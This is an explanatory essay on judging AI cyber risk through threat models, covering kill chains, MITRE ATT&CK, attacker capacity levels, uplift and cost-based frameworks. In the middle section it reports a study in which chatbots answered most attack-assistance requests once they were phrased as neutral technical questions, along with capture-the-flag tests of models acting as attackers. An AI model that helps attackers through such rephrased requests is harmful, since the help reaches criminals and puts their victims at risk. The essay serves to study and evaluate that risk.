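# Cybersecurity evaluations of AI built on threat models: what a model can do and how likely it is to help attackers

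## What is a cyber threat model?

A cyber threat model describes who attacks whom through computer networks, by what route, with what resources and to what end. Companies and governments use threat models to decide which defences to pay for. More recently, AI researchers have used them to work out how much an AI model could help attackers. Researchers can already test whether an AI model finds and exploits flaws in software, but these tests involve no real attackers or victims, and whether a capable model leads to more harm depends on both.

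*Enhancing Cybersecurity with Cyber Kill Chain*, a page by the American defence company Lockheed Martin, defines a threat as one or more people with intent, opportunity and capability. An AI model most directly affects capability. It may also create opportunity by finding a way into a system that nobody had noticed. Intent comes mostly from the attacker, although an attack that becomes easy enough may tempt people who would not have bothered before.

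### The parts of a threat model

A usable threat model specifies an actor, a target, a route (which security specialists often call a "vector"), the actor's resources and the harm the actor intends. Published lists of these elements vary a little. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) considered actor, target, vector, intent and the target's level of defence in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a report led by the AI risk organisation SaferAI. They then built their scenarios from only the actor, target and vector, reasoning that the target largely determines the level of defence and that intent can be inferred from the actor and the vector.

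One of their scenarios is an attack with ransomware, malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attackers can demand money for the key. The actor is an organised criminal group, and the target is a small company with money and valuable data. The route is a flaw in a program that the company exposes to the internet. The harm comes from "double extortion", in which the group locks the files and also steals a copy, then threatens to publish it. The group might have the resources to put as many as ten experienced professionals on an attack for some months, though few small firms would be worth that much effort.

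Changing one part gives a different threat model. Murray and colleagues pair this scenario with one in which the same kind of group attacks a large company by the same route, where the defences are better and the possible takings larger. In another threat model, a hobbyist targets the same small firm by emailing the bookkeeper a false invoice. A model that writes excellent attack code could help the ransomware group a great deal but be of little use to the hobbyist, who needs a persuasive message instead.

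### The attack chain

An attack chain is the sequence of stages an attack passes through, from gathering information to the final harm. The best-known version comes from Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, who worked on network security at Lockheed Martin. They adapted the "kill chain" of American military targeting, a series of steps in which a failure at any point stops the whole. Their chain for computer intrusions has seven stages, which in the ransomware case look roughly like this:

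1. Reconnaissance. The group researches possible victims and picks the firm.
2. Weaponization. It combines an exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of a flaw, with a tool for controlling a machine from afar.
3. Delivery. It gets this package to the firm's systems.
4. Exploitation. The exploit works, and the group's code runs on the firm's machine.
5. Installation. The group plants a lasting way back in.
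6. Command and control. The machine makes contact with a server that the group runs, and the attackers can now operate it directly.
7. Actions on objectives. They copy the files, encrypt the originals and send their demand.

Hutchins and colleagues, writing for defenders, point out that an attacker has to get through every stage, so a single defence that holds is enough to stop the attack. Their example is a seven-month campaign against one network. In December the defenders blocked the delivery and found that it contained an exploit for a previously unknown flaw (a "zero-day"). In March the attackers sent the same exploit in new packaging from new infrastructure, and got past the earlier detections. By June the defenders had updated their protections at every stage from weaponization to command and control. All three of the attackers' attempts failed. Hutchins and colleagues argue that a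 new exploit changes only one part of a longer process, and is wasted if the attackers give themselves away in another part.

That argument carries over to AI. A model that is very good at finding software flaws transforms one part of the chain but may leave the attacker to manage the rest as before. However, the encouraging conclusion depends on the defender studying each attempt and adapting faster than the attackers. Hutchins and colleagues were thinking of large organisations that well-funded spies target year after year. A small firm with no security staff learns nothing from a failed attack it never noticed, and a ransomware group that fails there can try another firm.

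How much help improves an attacker's chances depends on the stage it applies to. If an attacker must pass every stage, the chance of completing the attack is the product of the chances at each stage, given success at the earlier ones. In a hypothetical attack with a 90% chance at each of six stages and a 50% chance at the seventh, the attacker succeeds about 27% of the time. Help that makes success at the hard stage certain raises this to 53%, while help that does the same for one of the easy stages raises it only to 30%.

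### How MITRE ATT&CK differs

The other common way of describing attacks is MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. In *MITRE ATT&CK*, Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018) describe a tactic as an attacker's short-term goal during an operation, such as stealing passwords, and a technique as a means of reaching it. Techniques can be divided into more specific sub-techniques, and procedures are the particular ways attackers have carried out a technique. MITRE's researchers made the first version in 2013 to help them detect intruders already inside Windows networks. The first public release, in 2015, had nine tactics.

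The Enterprise part of the catalogue, which covers ordinary organisations' networks, now has 15 tactics and 227 techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October. Much of the research on AI and cyberattacks refers to 14 tactics because it is based on earlier versions. The number rose when MITRE split the old tactic of Defense Evasion into Stealth, which covers hiding, and Defense Impairment, which covers breaking the tools defenders rely on, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April.

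In MITRE's current list, Reconnaissance and Resource Development cover preparation. Initial Access, Execution and Persistence cover getting in, running malicious code and keeping access. Privilege Escalation means gaining higher permissions, and Credential Access means stealing account names and passwords. Stealth and Defense Impairment cover hiding from defenders and weakening their defenses. Attackers also explore the network (Discovery), spread through it (Lateral Movement), gather data (Collection), control the machines they have taken over (Command and Control) and send data out (Exfiltration). Impact means manipulating, interrupting or destroying the victim's systems and data, and it includes the encryption in a ransomware attack.

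Unlike Lockheed Martin's stages, ATT&CK's tactics have no fixed order, and MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that a single intrusion may not include all of them. An attacker may also return to the same tactic several times, for instance by stealing a new password on each machine. ATT&CK is also more detailed, especially about the later parts of an attack. Nearly everything the ransomware group does once it controls its first machine falls into Lockheed Martin's seventh stage, whereas ATT&CK separates exploring, spreading, stealing and encrypting. Anyone assessing whether an AI model could get from one infected laptop to the whole company needs those distinctions.

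ATT&CK records attacker behaviour that people have observed, so it tends to lag behind what attackers are doing. A method that nobody has yet seen an attacker use has no obvious place in it. MITRE's October release added techniques that use AI and an entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. Strom and colleagues warn against treating ATT&CK as a checklist.

### How capable is the attacker?

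Much of the literature rates an actor's resources on a scale of operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5. The scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), a study by the research organisation RAND of how AI companies could stop thieves from copying the learned parameters of their models. The table condenses the definitions as reprinted in a later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026). Its numbers are rough upper limits for a single operation.

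| Level | People | Time | Budget | Starting position | Typical operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional expertise | Days | $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access to the target | Hobbyists; experienced hackers attacking at random |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Weeks | $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access | Lone professionals; able groups on low-priority jobs |
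| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access; or an insider with access but far fewer resources | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state help, such as legal cover | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
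| OC5 | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

RAND's scale classifies operations, not the people behind them. A skilled gang that launches an untargeted attack is running an OC2 operation, and the same gang may run an OC3 operation the following month. The top cyber powers can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year but reserve OC5 for a handful. Murray and colleagues use "OC3 actors" to mean actors whose operations reach OC3 at most.

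The levels are thresholds along a continuum, and each includes the capacities of those below it. RAND acknowledges that a single scale is a simplification, since it combines money, staff, expertise, infrastructure and prior access into one number. This becomes a problem with AI because a model might replace some of the expertise and many of the working hours, but it cannot give a criminal gang a government's legal protection or access that an intelligence agency spent decades building. A statement that AI lifts OC2 attackers to OC3 is therefore incomplete without an explanation of which of these resources the AI supplies.

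### Capability, uplift and the baseline

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do on set tasks, regardless of who might use it. Many are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a specially prepared system and retrieve a hidden string of text. Uplift is how much better an attacker does with AI than without it. Measuring uplift requires comparing the two cases, for example by testing novices who have AI and novices who don't.

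What a model can do may not match how likely it is to help attackers, as RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* illustrates. In an earlier RAND study, people with AI assistance struggled with a set of hacking challenges, and the researchers found no statistically significant uplift. They later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running newer models. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, using simple prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge. Because the agent needed hardly any human skill, the result strongly suggests that a novice could now do far better with AI than without. However, the later test had no comparison group, and its targets were exercises rather than real systems.

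To say that AI adds risk, one also needs a baseline, which is the level of attacks, success or harm to expect without meaningful help from AI. Murray and colleagues estimate theirs from incident data, mostly from the two or three years before their report, when few attackers used AI. New data will become steadily less suitable for estimating a baseline, because the attackers may already have had help from AI.

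Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what exists without it. Murray and colleagues calculate it for AI as a whole, as the difference between the baseline and a world in which every attacker in the scenario makes full use of AI. A company deciding whether to release one more model needs to know how much risk that model adds when attackers can already get others. That amount can be small even if the model's risk looks large compared with a world without AI.

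### Four ways to make attacks worse

AI can raise the risk in several ways, and researchers have given them overlapping names. Murray and colleagues start from a simple product:

expected yearly harm = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

They measure harm in US dollars for consistency, but note that cyberattacks can also cause psychological harm, physical harm and death.

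AI might increase the number of attacks, which Murray and colleagues call "volume uplift", by enabling more people to attack or by doing some of the attackers' work so that each can attack more often. It might also make each attempt more likely to succeed ("efficacy uplift"), or bring larger, richer and better-defended victims within reach ("target uplift"). The possibility of target uplift is why they modelled both the small firm and the large one. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, categorises uplift differently. It uses "capability uplift" for more people becoming able to launch sophisticated attacks, and "throughput uplift" for greater scale and speed.

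Because the factors multiply, modest increases in each can greatly increase the total harm. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 100 groups each make ten attempts a year on small firms, one attempt in twenty succeeds, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected harm is $10 million a year. If AI raises each of these four factors by a fifth, the total rises to about $20.7 million, slightly more than double.

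The factors may also move in opposite directions. If AI brings in many unskilled beginners, the number of actors rises while the average chance of success falls, so the total could change much less than the number of actors. A score on a hacking test doesn't directly measure any of these four factors. Yet the decision that developers and governments face depends on the product of all four, because they need to know how much more likely a real attacker is to cause harm, given what a model can do.

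## Why is a test score not a measure of danger?

A model that does well on hacking tests leads to more harm only if all of the following are true:

1. Somebody wants to carry out an attack.
2. They can get the model.
3. It gives them something that their existing tools and skills do not.
4. Their target fails to stop the attack.

A test score does not measure what anyone wants to do with a model or who can get it. It only partly shows what an attacker would gain, because the gain also depends on what the attacker could already do. The usual exercises also have passive targets, so RAND's researchers want tests with active defenders who can detect and counter an attack.

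Because every condition is necessary, a low score can be more informative than a high one. If a model can't do a task, it is unlikely to help anyone who needs that task done. A high score doesn't show whether the other conditions are met. However, a low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to bring out the model's abilities. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that outsiders with better supporting software have reportedly got more hacking ability out of some models than pre-release testing had found.

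In the spring of 2026, the difference between ability and danger became a subject of public argument. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that had found thousands of software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. Officials in several countries met banks to assess the risk. A month later, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) quoted security practitioners who were much calmer. Cynthia Kaiser, a former senior FBI official, said that ransomware attacks were already happening in under an hour and that most threats didn't rely on AI. A researcher with early access to Mythos thought it was an improvement, but said that for months, if not years, AI had been finding more flaws than people could deal with. The model's computing demands also limited who could use it.

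These people accepted that Mythos was good at finding flaws but doubted that attackers would gain much from it, at least immediately. The same researcher, though, said that Mythos needed less detailed instructions than earlier models, which lowers the barrier for beginners. Nine days before the article appeared, Google had announced the first known case of a major cybercrime group using AI to find a new flaw, which the group planned to exploit on a large scale.

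### Adding adoption and impact

In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) of Cisco object that many papers on benchmarks for large language models (LLMs) treat a model's success at a task as direct evidence of risk. Conventional risk analysis identifies a hazard, then estimates how often it will occur and how bad the consequences will be. A benchmark identifies a hazard and helps estimate how often it will occur, because attackers are more likely to use something that works, but it doesn't estimate the consequences. Lukošiūtė and Swanda therefore want assessments to cover a model's capability, its adoption by threat actors and its potential impact.

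They expect attackers to adopt an AI tool if it cuts costs, lets them attack many more victims at once, is easy to use, or gets past defences at least as well as their current methods. Impact depends on who adopts the tool, whether it makes a new kind of attack possible, and whether it brings in people who couldn't attack before. The table summarises how they applied these criteria to two uses of AI.

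| Question | AI-written phishing emails | A chatbot that answers attackers' technical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Can models do it? | Yes | About half the time |
| Does it cut costs? | Yes, for the writing | Not significantly |
| Does it allow many more attacks? | Attackers can keep operating at scale | No, it only makes work somewhat faster |
| Is it easy to use? | Yes | It helps people learn, but complete novices still can't run an attack |
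| Does it help evade defences? | Possibly, because the writing is more fluent | Probably not |
| Who would use it? | Anyone from petty criminals to states | A broad range, including state-backed groups |
| Is the attack new? | No | No, it speeds up known methods |
| Does it create more attackers? | Not meaningfully | Not substantially |

Phishing emails trick people into giving away passwords or opening malicious files, and language models can write them. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but the FBI's complaint centre saw no notable increase in phishing in 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit that counts attacks, saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden fall, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom, a service that gave away web addresses. If losing free addresses reduced phishing more than AI-written text increased it, the difficulty of writing emails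 was probably not the main limit on phishing.

Tests may also have measured the wrong skill. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite Cormac Herley's argument that scammers write obviously dubious emails on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. If he is right, a test of how convincing a model's emails are would not measure how useful the model is to those scammers.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda allowed for another explanation, that attackers were simply slow to adopt the tools. Later evidence fits that explanation. Bengio and colleagues judge that AI very likely contributed to the rise in phishing and deepfakes (convincing fake audio or video) between 2024 and 2025, since the task is well within models' abilities and several sources report attackers using them for it. The flat figures for 2023, though good evidence about that year, were therefore a poor guide to what would happen two years later.

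Research on "adversarial examples" is a stronger precedent. These are inputs, such as slightly altered pictures, that fool a machine-learning system. A paper first posted in 2013 had more than 18,000 citations when Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote, over 7,700 of them on adversarial examples in image classification. Yet they knew of no documented case of criminals using mathematically optimised adversarial examples to do harm in a working system. People who wanted to fool a camera used simpler methods, such as wearing a mask.

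### A test of chatbots as attackers' assistants

Lukošiūtė and Swanda then tried their approach on a kind of misuse that AI companies had already reported, in which attackers ask an ordinary chatbot for technical help. They wrote 100 requests based on techniques in MITRE ATT&CK. Each was a small task that might come up in the middle of an attack, such as debugging code. The requests covered running code, keeping access, hiding, stealing credentials and several other tactics, but not initial access or lateral movement.

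Each request had a version that revealed its malicious purpose and a version phrased as a neutral technical question. Lukošiūtė and Swanda measured compliance, meaning how often the model didn't refuse. For the neutral questions they also measured accuracy, by checking answers for expected strings or by running the model's code. For comparison, they included 40 blatant requests for help with cybercrime from HarmBench, an existing test of whether models refuse harmful requests.

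| Model | Complied with HarmBench requests | Complied when the purpose was clear | Complied with neutral questions | Answered neutral questions correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 64% | 93% | 55% |
| GPT-4 | 13% | 68% | 99% | 52% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34% | 81% | 90% | 33% |

These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the numbers are now only of historical interest. They were rough even then, because the question set was small and string matching can mark a correct answer wrong. But the gap between the columns still matters. A developer that looked only at HarmBench would have concluded that its model refused most attackers, even though the model answered nearly all the questions that Lukošiūtė and Swanda thought attackers would really ask. Many of those questions also have legitimate uses, so refusing them all would have been a poor solution.

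Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk as moderate, despite compliance above 90% and accuracy of about 50%. The assistants made attackers a little faster and helped them learn known techniques, but didn't greatly reduce costs or allow attacks on a much larger scale. Complete novices couldn't use them well because doing so took some technical knowledge. State-backed groups might use them too, but for things those groups could already do.

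That is a reasonable reading of the assistants of early 2025, but it is a judgement. Lukošiūtė and Swanda put no numbers on adoption or impact and give no rule for combining the answers, so another analyst could accept everything in their table and call the risk low or high. Several of their reasons for calling it moderate were also facts about capability. The assistants didn't help novices much because they were often wrong and couldn't carry out an attack for them. Lukošiūtė and Swanda recognised this, writing that they might become more concerned about novices if a downloadable model without safety training scored much higher, and that publicly available tools to automate the later stages of a ransomware attack would raise the risk considerably.

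RAND's later test of a coding agent suggests that part of that change has since happened. The rating therefore can't be applied to current models, although the questions behind it still can.

### Capability is hard to measure too

Capability may also be hard to measure, although the argument so far has treated it as the easy part. In June 2026, the American National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity*, a "rapid expert consultation" (a short report for decision-makers). One of its five key takeaways is that AI's cyber capabilities are advancing faster than people's ability to measure them.

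The consultation gives two reasons why risk is hard to assess. First, there is no widely accepted framework for evaluating how well AI systems perform offensive or defensive tasks, or for tracking how that changes. Second, generative AI comes without clear guarantees about its behaviour, so even expert users may be unable to predict what it will do, particularly when an adversary is involved. The National Academies argue that policymakers and practitioners therefore struggle to judge how strongly to respond.

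The problem is partly older than AI. The consultation's terms of reference assume that cybersecurity lacks reliable metrics, and its comparison with the years around 2000, when companies and households rushed onto the internet, suggests why that matters. Capability was easy to demonstrate then and security was hard to quantify, so security often came second. Systematic measurement of risk became more central only gradually, after major incidents. Without a reliable way to measure how secure an ordinary company is, it is also difficult to measure how much less secure a new model makes it.

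David Slater co-founded Armadin, a company that uses AI agents to attack its clients' systems and find their weaknesses. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), he says his agents surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. Yet he thinks the field is "very far away" from measuring whether a model can do something dangerous in a real environment. Once several models get nearly everything right on a benchmark, it can no longer show which of them is more capable, let alone more dangerous.

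The experts in the consultation still expect AI to favour attackers in the near term, because it can reduce the steps and time needed to find flaws, write exploits and deceive people. Defenders have to validate alerts, coordinate teams and install fixes without breaking anything, which is harder to speed up. In the longer term, the experts think continuous AI-driven defence could shift the advantage to defenders. The experts think the direction of the risk is clear but admit that nobody can measure its size. They base their view on how the two kinds of work are organised rather than on a measured rise in harm, and the consultation makes no formal findings or recommendations.

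### The case for relying on capability

Because danger depends on attackers, measuring it requires studying them, but they are hard to observe. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, a post on the newsletter Attack Surface AI, lists six sources of information. Capability tests, AI's record in legitimate security work and publicly available hacking tools mostly show what attackers could do. Only underground forums, forensic work after incidents and AI companies' usage logs show what they are doing. Companies hold some of this information and may not share it, and an attacker who runs a downloadable model on their own machine leaves no logs with an AI company.

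The limited evidence on whether AI helps attackers tends to come late, because forensic work begins after an attack. Bengio and colleagues point out that this work rarely allows confident attribution, so a rise in recorded attacks might reflect help from AI, better detection or something unrelated. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, while governments that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed. A capability test can at least provide some evidence before a model is released.

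In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) suggest that companies use limits on risk to help choose limits on capability, then rely mainly on the capability limits. A limit on risk could cap how much a model may add to the chance that criminals cause a given amount of economic damage. Other industries already use such limits. In American aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler and colleagues agree that limits on risk are more principled than limits on capability, but consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable to base decisions on. They also worry that companies would have an incentive to produce artificially low estimates.

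The difficulty that Koessler and colleagues described two years ago in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* remains. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it extremely difficult to build a risk model that covers every scenario, and recommends starting with a few. But a measure isn't a good guide to harm just because it is easier to obtain. Koessler and colleagues themselves say it is unclear whether the capability limits that companies have set keep risk acceptable.

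A well-chosen test can reduce that problem by taking the attacker into account from the start. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) imagine an official who fears that software developers employed at power plants or similar sites will use AI to attack those sites. The test needs to measure whether the model lets these insiders move between machines inside the network. It doesn't need to measure general programming ability, which they already have, or the ability to research the target from outside. One possible threshold, which also accounts for the defences, is whether the model can help them move between machines without standard security software detecting it. Gekker and colleagues want experts to agree on the threshold in advance, to avoid arguments about what counts as dangerous once the results are in.

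Passing such a test would mean much more than a good score on a general hacking benchmark, because the test accounts for what attackers can do and the obstacles they face. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly defines a capability threshold as the level at which access to a model would significantly increase someone's ability to cause severe harm, compared with existing tools. (AGI is artificial general intelligence.) Neither approach estimates how many people would try to cause harm.

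Supporters of capability thresholds can answer that some people will use AI for attacks once it is capable enough. Lukošiūtė and Swanda themselves list lower costs, larger scale, ease of use and better evasion as reasons to adopt it, and a more capable model can improve all four. They cite an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that AI did tasks within its ability at about a thirtieth of the cost of human labour. Savings like that could persuade someone to attack a firm that would otherwise be too small to be worth a week's work.

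This reasoning is strongest for financially motivated crime. Many criminals already want money but don't attack because it takes too much skill or time, and AI may reduce both. The reasoning is weaker for a government that could already damage a rival's power grid but refrains because it fears retaliation, since a better model doesn't remove that fear.

### What the two sides disagree about

The two sides disagree less than the title of Lukošiūtė and Swanda's paper suggests, and none of the researchers discussed here defends judging danger from a general hacking score alone. Lukošiūtė and Swanda agree that strong benchmark results make misuse more likely, and they think their own framework has probably missed crucial factors. They respond to the objection that broad testing gives early warning of capabilities whose importance nobody foresaw by saying that researchers can't study everything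 and need some way to choose what to study. On the other side, Koessler and colleagues would give risk estimates a larger role if those estimates became more reliable, and Gekker and colleagues want evaluators to begin with a threat model.

One of the remaining factual disagreements is whether an attacker still needs skill. Nadya Bliss, a co-author of the National Academies consultation, says in Arizona State University's *AI is a cybersecurity problem — and also a solution* (2026) that sophisticated attacks no longer require a sophisticated attacker. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of data from the cybercrime underground, reports that criminals have widely taken up "vibe coding", or having AI write programs from plain-language descriptions, but that only those with existing skills use it effectively. Both could be right, since RAND's experiment supports Bliss about what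 an unskilled person could do with a good agent, while the underground data reflect what criminals had managed by early 2026. The gap might close quickly, or novices might turn out to lack something other than technical help.

Another factual question is how long restricting a model keeps it from attackers. The National Academies think controls on access may delay attackers but are unlikely to keep working as capable models spread around the world. CyberScoop's *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (2026) reports that by August researchers were increasingly worried about cheaper, more efficient models as well as the most advanced ones. If the cheaper models catch up within months, a high score for a restricted model is an early warning of what most attackers will soon have. Defenders have much longer to fix the flaws the restricted model finds if catching up takes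 years.

Better evidence could settle these questions, but it can't settle how cautious to be in the meantime. Gekker and colleagues describe two possible mistakes. A test that misses a dangerous capability may lead to a harmful release, while one that is too strict holds back useful models and makes people less likely to trust the test when a real danger appears. A hospital with old equipment that it can't easily update and a security company that wants to use the model to check its clients' software might agree on every fact above and still disagree about whether to release the model.

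## Which steps of an attack would AI make cheaper?

Cheaper attacks tend to attract more attackers, so cost is one way to connect what a model can do with what attackers are likely to do. Rodriguez and colleagues built Google DeepMind's framework on this idea. They set out to find the expensive stages of an attack, test whether a model can do them, and calculate how much cheaper the attack becomes. They completed much of this work but never published the final calculation.

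### The cost argument

Rodriguez and colleagues argue that AI's main danger in cybersecurity is that it could sharply reduce the time, money and skill needed for stages of an attack that used to be slow, expensive or too hard for less skilled attackers. One of their examples is the search for a zero-day, which can take specialists months. While it takes that long, only well-funded and highly skilled groups can do it regularly, and the expense protects potential victims from other attackers.

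Cost here means time, labour, specialised knowledge and the difficulty of repeating an attack against more victims. AI can reduce one of these without reducing the others. A model that explains an unfamiliar system to a beginner reduces the knowledge an attack requires, even if the attack takes just as long. A model that writes a thousand personalised emails mostly makes the attack easier to repeat.

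The high cost of developing exploits has helped protect software with few users, according to *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026). Taking a program apart, writing an exploit and checking that it works cost about the same whether the program has a hundred users or a hundred million, so attackers concentrate on popular programs. Suppose an exploit costs $100,000 to develop, and each company it works on is worth $1,000 to the attacker. A program that 10,000 companies use is worth attacking, but one that 50 companies use isn't. If AI cuts the development cost to $20,000, the program used by 50 companies becomes worth attacking too.

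Organisations with weak defences are in a similar position. Many have spent little on security because they assumed attackers had no strong reason to target them, and cheaper attacks could make that assumption wrong. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) adds that AI will let attackers develop exploits sooner, so these organisations would need to fix flaws faster than even the best defenders do today.

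### Choosing a basket of attacks

Economists measure inflation by tracking the price of a basket of typical goods. Rodriguez and colleagues propose doing the same for attacks, in four stages:

1. Put together a basket of representative attacks.
2. Find the bottlenecks in each attack.
3. Choose tests of the skills that attackers need at those bottlenecks.
4. Run the tests on a model and turn the results into a "cost differential score", which compares the cost of a stage with and without AI.

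The basket has seven types of attack. Phishing and malware (malicious software) are the most familiar. Denial-of-service attacks flood a system with traffic until it stops working, and man-in-the-middle attacks intercept communications between two parties. SQL injection slips commands to a database through a website's input fields, and cross-site scripting plants malicious code in pages that other people visit. The seventh type is the zero-day attack.

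They chose these categories based on how common each attack is, how severe its consequences can be, and how much AI might help. SQL injection, for example, is very common, while zero-day attacks are often the work of advanced groups and can do severe damage. The categories overlap, since Stuxnet, their example of a zero-day attack, was also malware. The categories also leave out who is attacking whom, which Barrett, Murray and colleagues made central to their scenarios for SaferAI.

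A basket can also become out of date. When beef gets expensive, people buy chicken, and a price index still based on beef will overstate what they spend. Attackers will presumably switch to whatever AI makes cheapest, which could be outside the basket. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore intend to keep updating theirs.

### What the 12,000 instances are

Rodriguez and colleagues based the basket partly on more than 12,000 real-world attempts to use AI in cyberattacks that Google's Threat Intelligence Group had catalogued. That total doesn't show how often the model helped or how often an attack followed.

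The attempts came from known state-linked groups in more than 20 countries, all using Google's Gemini. The data therefore exclude ordinary criminals and hobbyists, state-linked groups that Google hadn't identified, and anyone using another company's model or running one on their own computer. Google Threat Intelligence Group's later *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) also covers tools from other companies.

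Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025), in *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI*, write that the attempts helped them identify how these attacks unfold. I expect requests to a chatbot to be better evidence of what attackers want help with than of what holds them back. Attackers may ask for help with something easy because they know the model is good at it, and may not bother asking about the hard parts.

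The bottleneck analysis therefore needed other data.

### Where the expensive steps are

Rodriguez and colleagues first listed the bottlenecks in each type of attack except cross-site scripting. They used phase-by-phase reconstructions of real attacks from Mandiant, a Google-owned company that helps organisations recover from breaches. In a zero-day attack, for example, the attacker has to find the flaw, write a reliable exploit, use it before the developer issues a fix, keep it secret and choose targets where it will do the most damage. The lists contain 27 bottlenecks for six types of attack, which is too many to set priorities by, and the lists don't include costs.

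Rodriguez and colleagues then asked ten of Google's offensive security experts to estimate costs for 13 famous attacks since 2010. These included Stuxnet, the WannaCry and NotPetya outbreaks, the SolarWinds espionage campaign and the Equifax data breach. Each expert took two attacks and estimated what every phase would cost a Google security expert of median skill without AI. For seven of the attacks, two experts made independent estimates. For the other six, one expert made the estimates and a second then commented on them.

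The experts gave their answers in days of work and direct expenses. Rodriguez and colleagues converted the days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year, and counted a phase as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the attack's total resources.

| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of resources | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 | 36% | $206,700 |
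| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% | $44,800 |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 18% | $525,000 |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% | $19,300 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% | $15,800 |
| Command and control | 3 | 6% | $17,300 |
| Installation | 2 | 3% | $8,300 |

Weaponization stands out at $206,700, which pays for about five months of an expert's time at the assumed salary. The average for actions on objectives is even higher, but almost entirely because of SolarWinds. Without that attack, it drops to $16,500. In the major data breaches, the bottlenecks were spread more evenly across the stages.

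The 10% cut-off for a bottleneck is low, since seven stages with equal costs would each take about 14% of the total and all count as bottlenecks. Each stage's share of the cost is more informative than the bottleneck label, but it still reflects what the attack costs an expert. The cost argument is largely about beginners, and a beginner may be unable to complete a stage that takes a Google specialist two days.

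The survey also can't show where ordinary attacks usually fail, because all 13 attacks were exceptionally serious and the attackers got far enough to become famous. The experts worked from detailed descriptions of what the attackers had done, and copying a known attack is likely to be cheaper than planning one, because planning involves dead ends.

### The trial of Gemini 2.0 Flash

To test a model on these bottlenecks, Rodriguez and colleagues used 50 capture-the-flag challenges from an unpublished collection owned by the company Pattern Labs, so the model was unlikely to have seen the answers in training. Some challenges required the model to find and exploit a flaw in a single machine or service, others to avoid detection, and others to work through a simulated network.

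The model was Gemini 2.0 Flash experimental, which is now of historical interest only. It had 30 interactions per challenge, each limited to one command. The paper contains two sets of results, one in its introduction and one in its results section:

| Difficulty | Challenges | Solved, according to the results section | Solved, according to the introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strawman (basic instruction following) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
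| Easy | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Medium | 28 | 4 | 4 |
| Hard | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 50 | 11 | 12 |

Rodriguez and colleagues ran the tests with two different sets of supporting software, which may explain the difference. Either way, the model solved few challenges above the easy level. It often made small errors in its commands, which are especially damaging in a long task. It also tended to use generic strategies or keep trying minor variations of the same idea. They concluded that the model couldn't carry out a whole attack or give attackers a breakthrough.

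Its success rate varied a lot by skill:

- 40% for operational security, which means staying hidden and avoiding identification
- 30% for developing malware
- 11% for gathering information
- 6% for exploiting vulnerabilities

From this, Rodriguez and colleagues argue that researchers have paid too much attention to exploits and too little to how AI could help attackers stay hidden and keep their access. They are probably right that other tests neglected these skills, but the evidence that AI is especially good at them is weak. The four percentages are consistent with 6 challenges out of 15, 3 out of 10, 1 out of 9 and 1 out of 16, which add up to the 11 solved. A few easier or harder challenges could have changed the order. Rodriguez and colleagues themselves suggest the model may have done better at operational security because those challenges depended less on long sequences of perfectly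 written commands.

The model's strongest skill also matters mainly in installation and in command and control, which together made up less than 10% of the cost in the expert survey. Its 30% success rate at developing malware may have mattered more, because that work is mostly part of weaponization.

### The missing score

Rodriguez and colleagues report the share of challenges solved and a heat map of where AI might reduce costs, but no cost differential score. The map covers six of the seven attack types, again leaving out cross-site scripting, and doesn't show how many hours or dollars AI would save.

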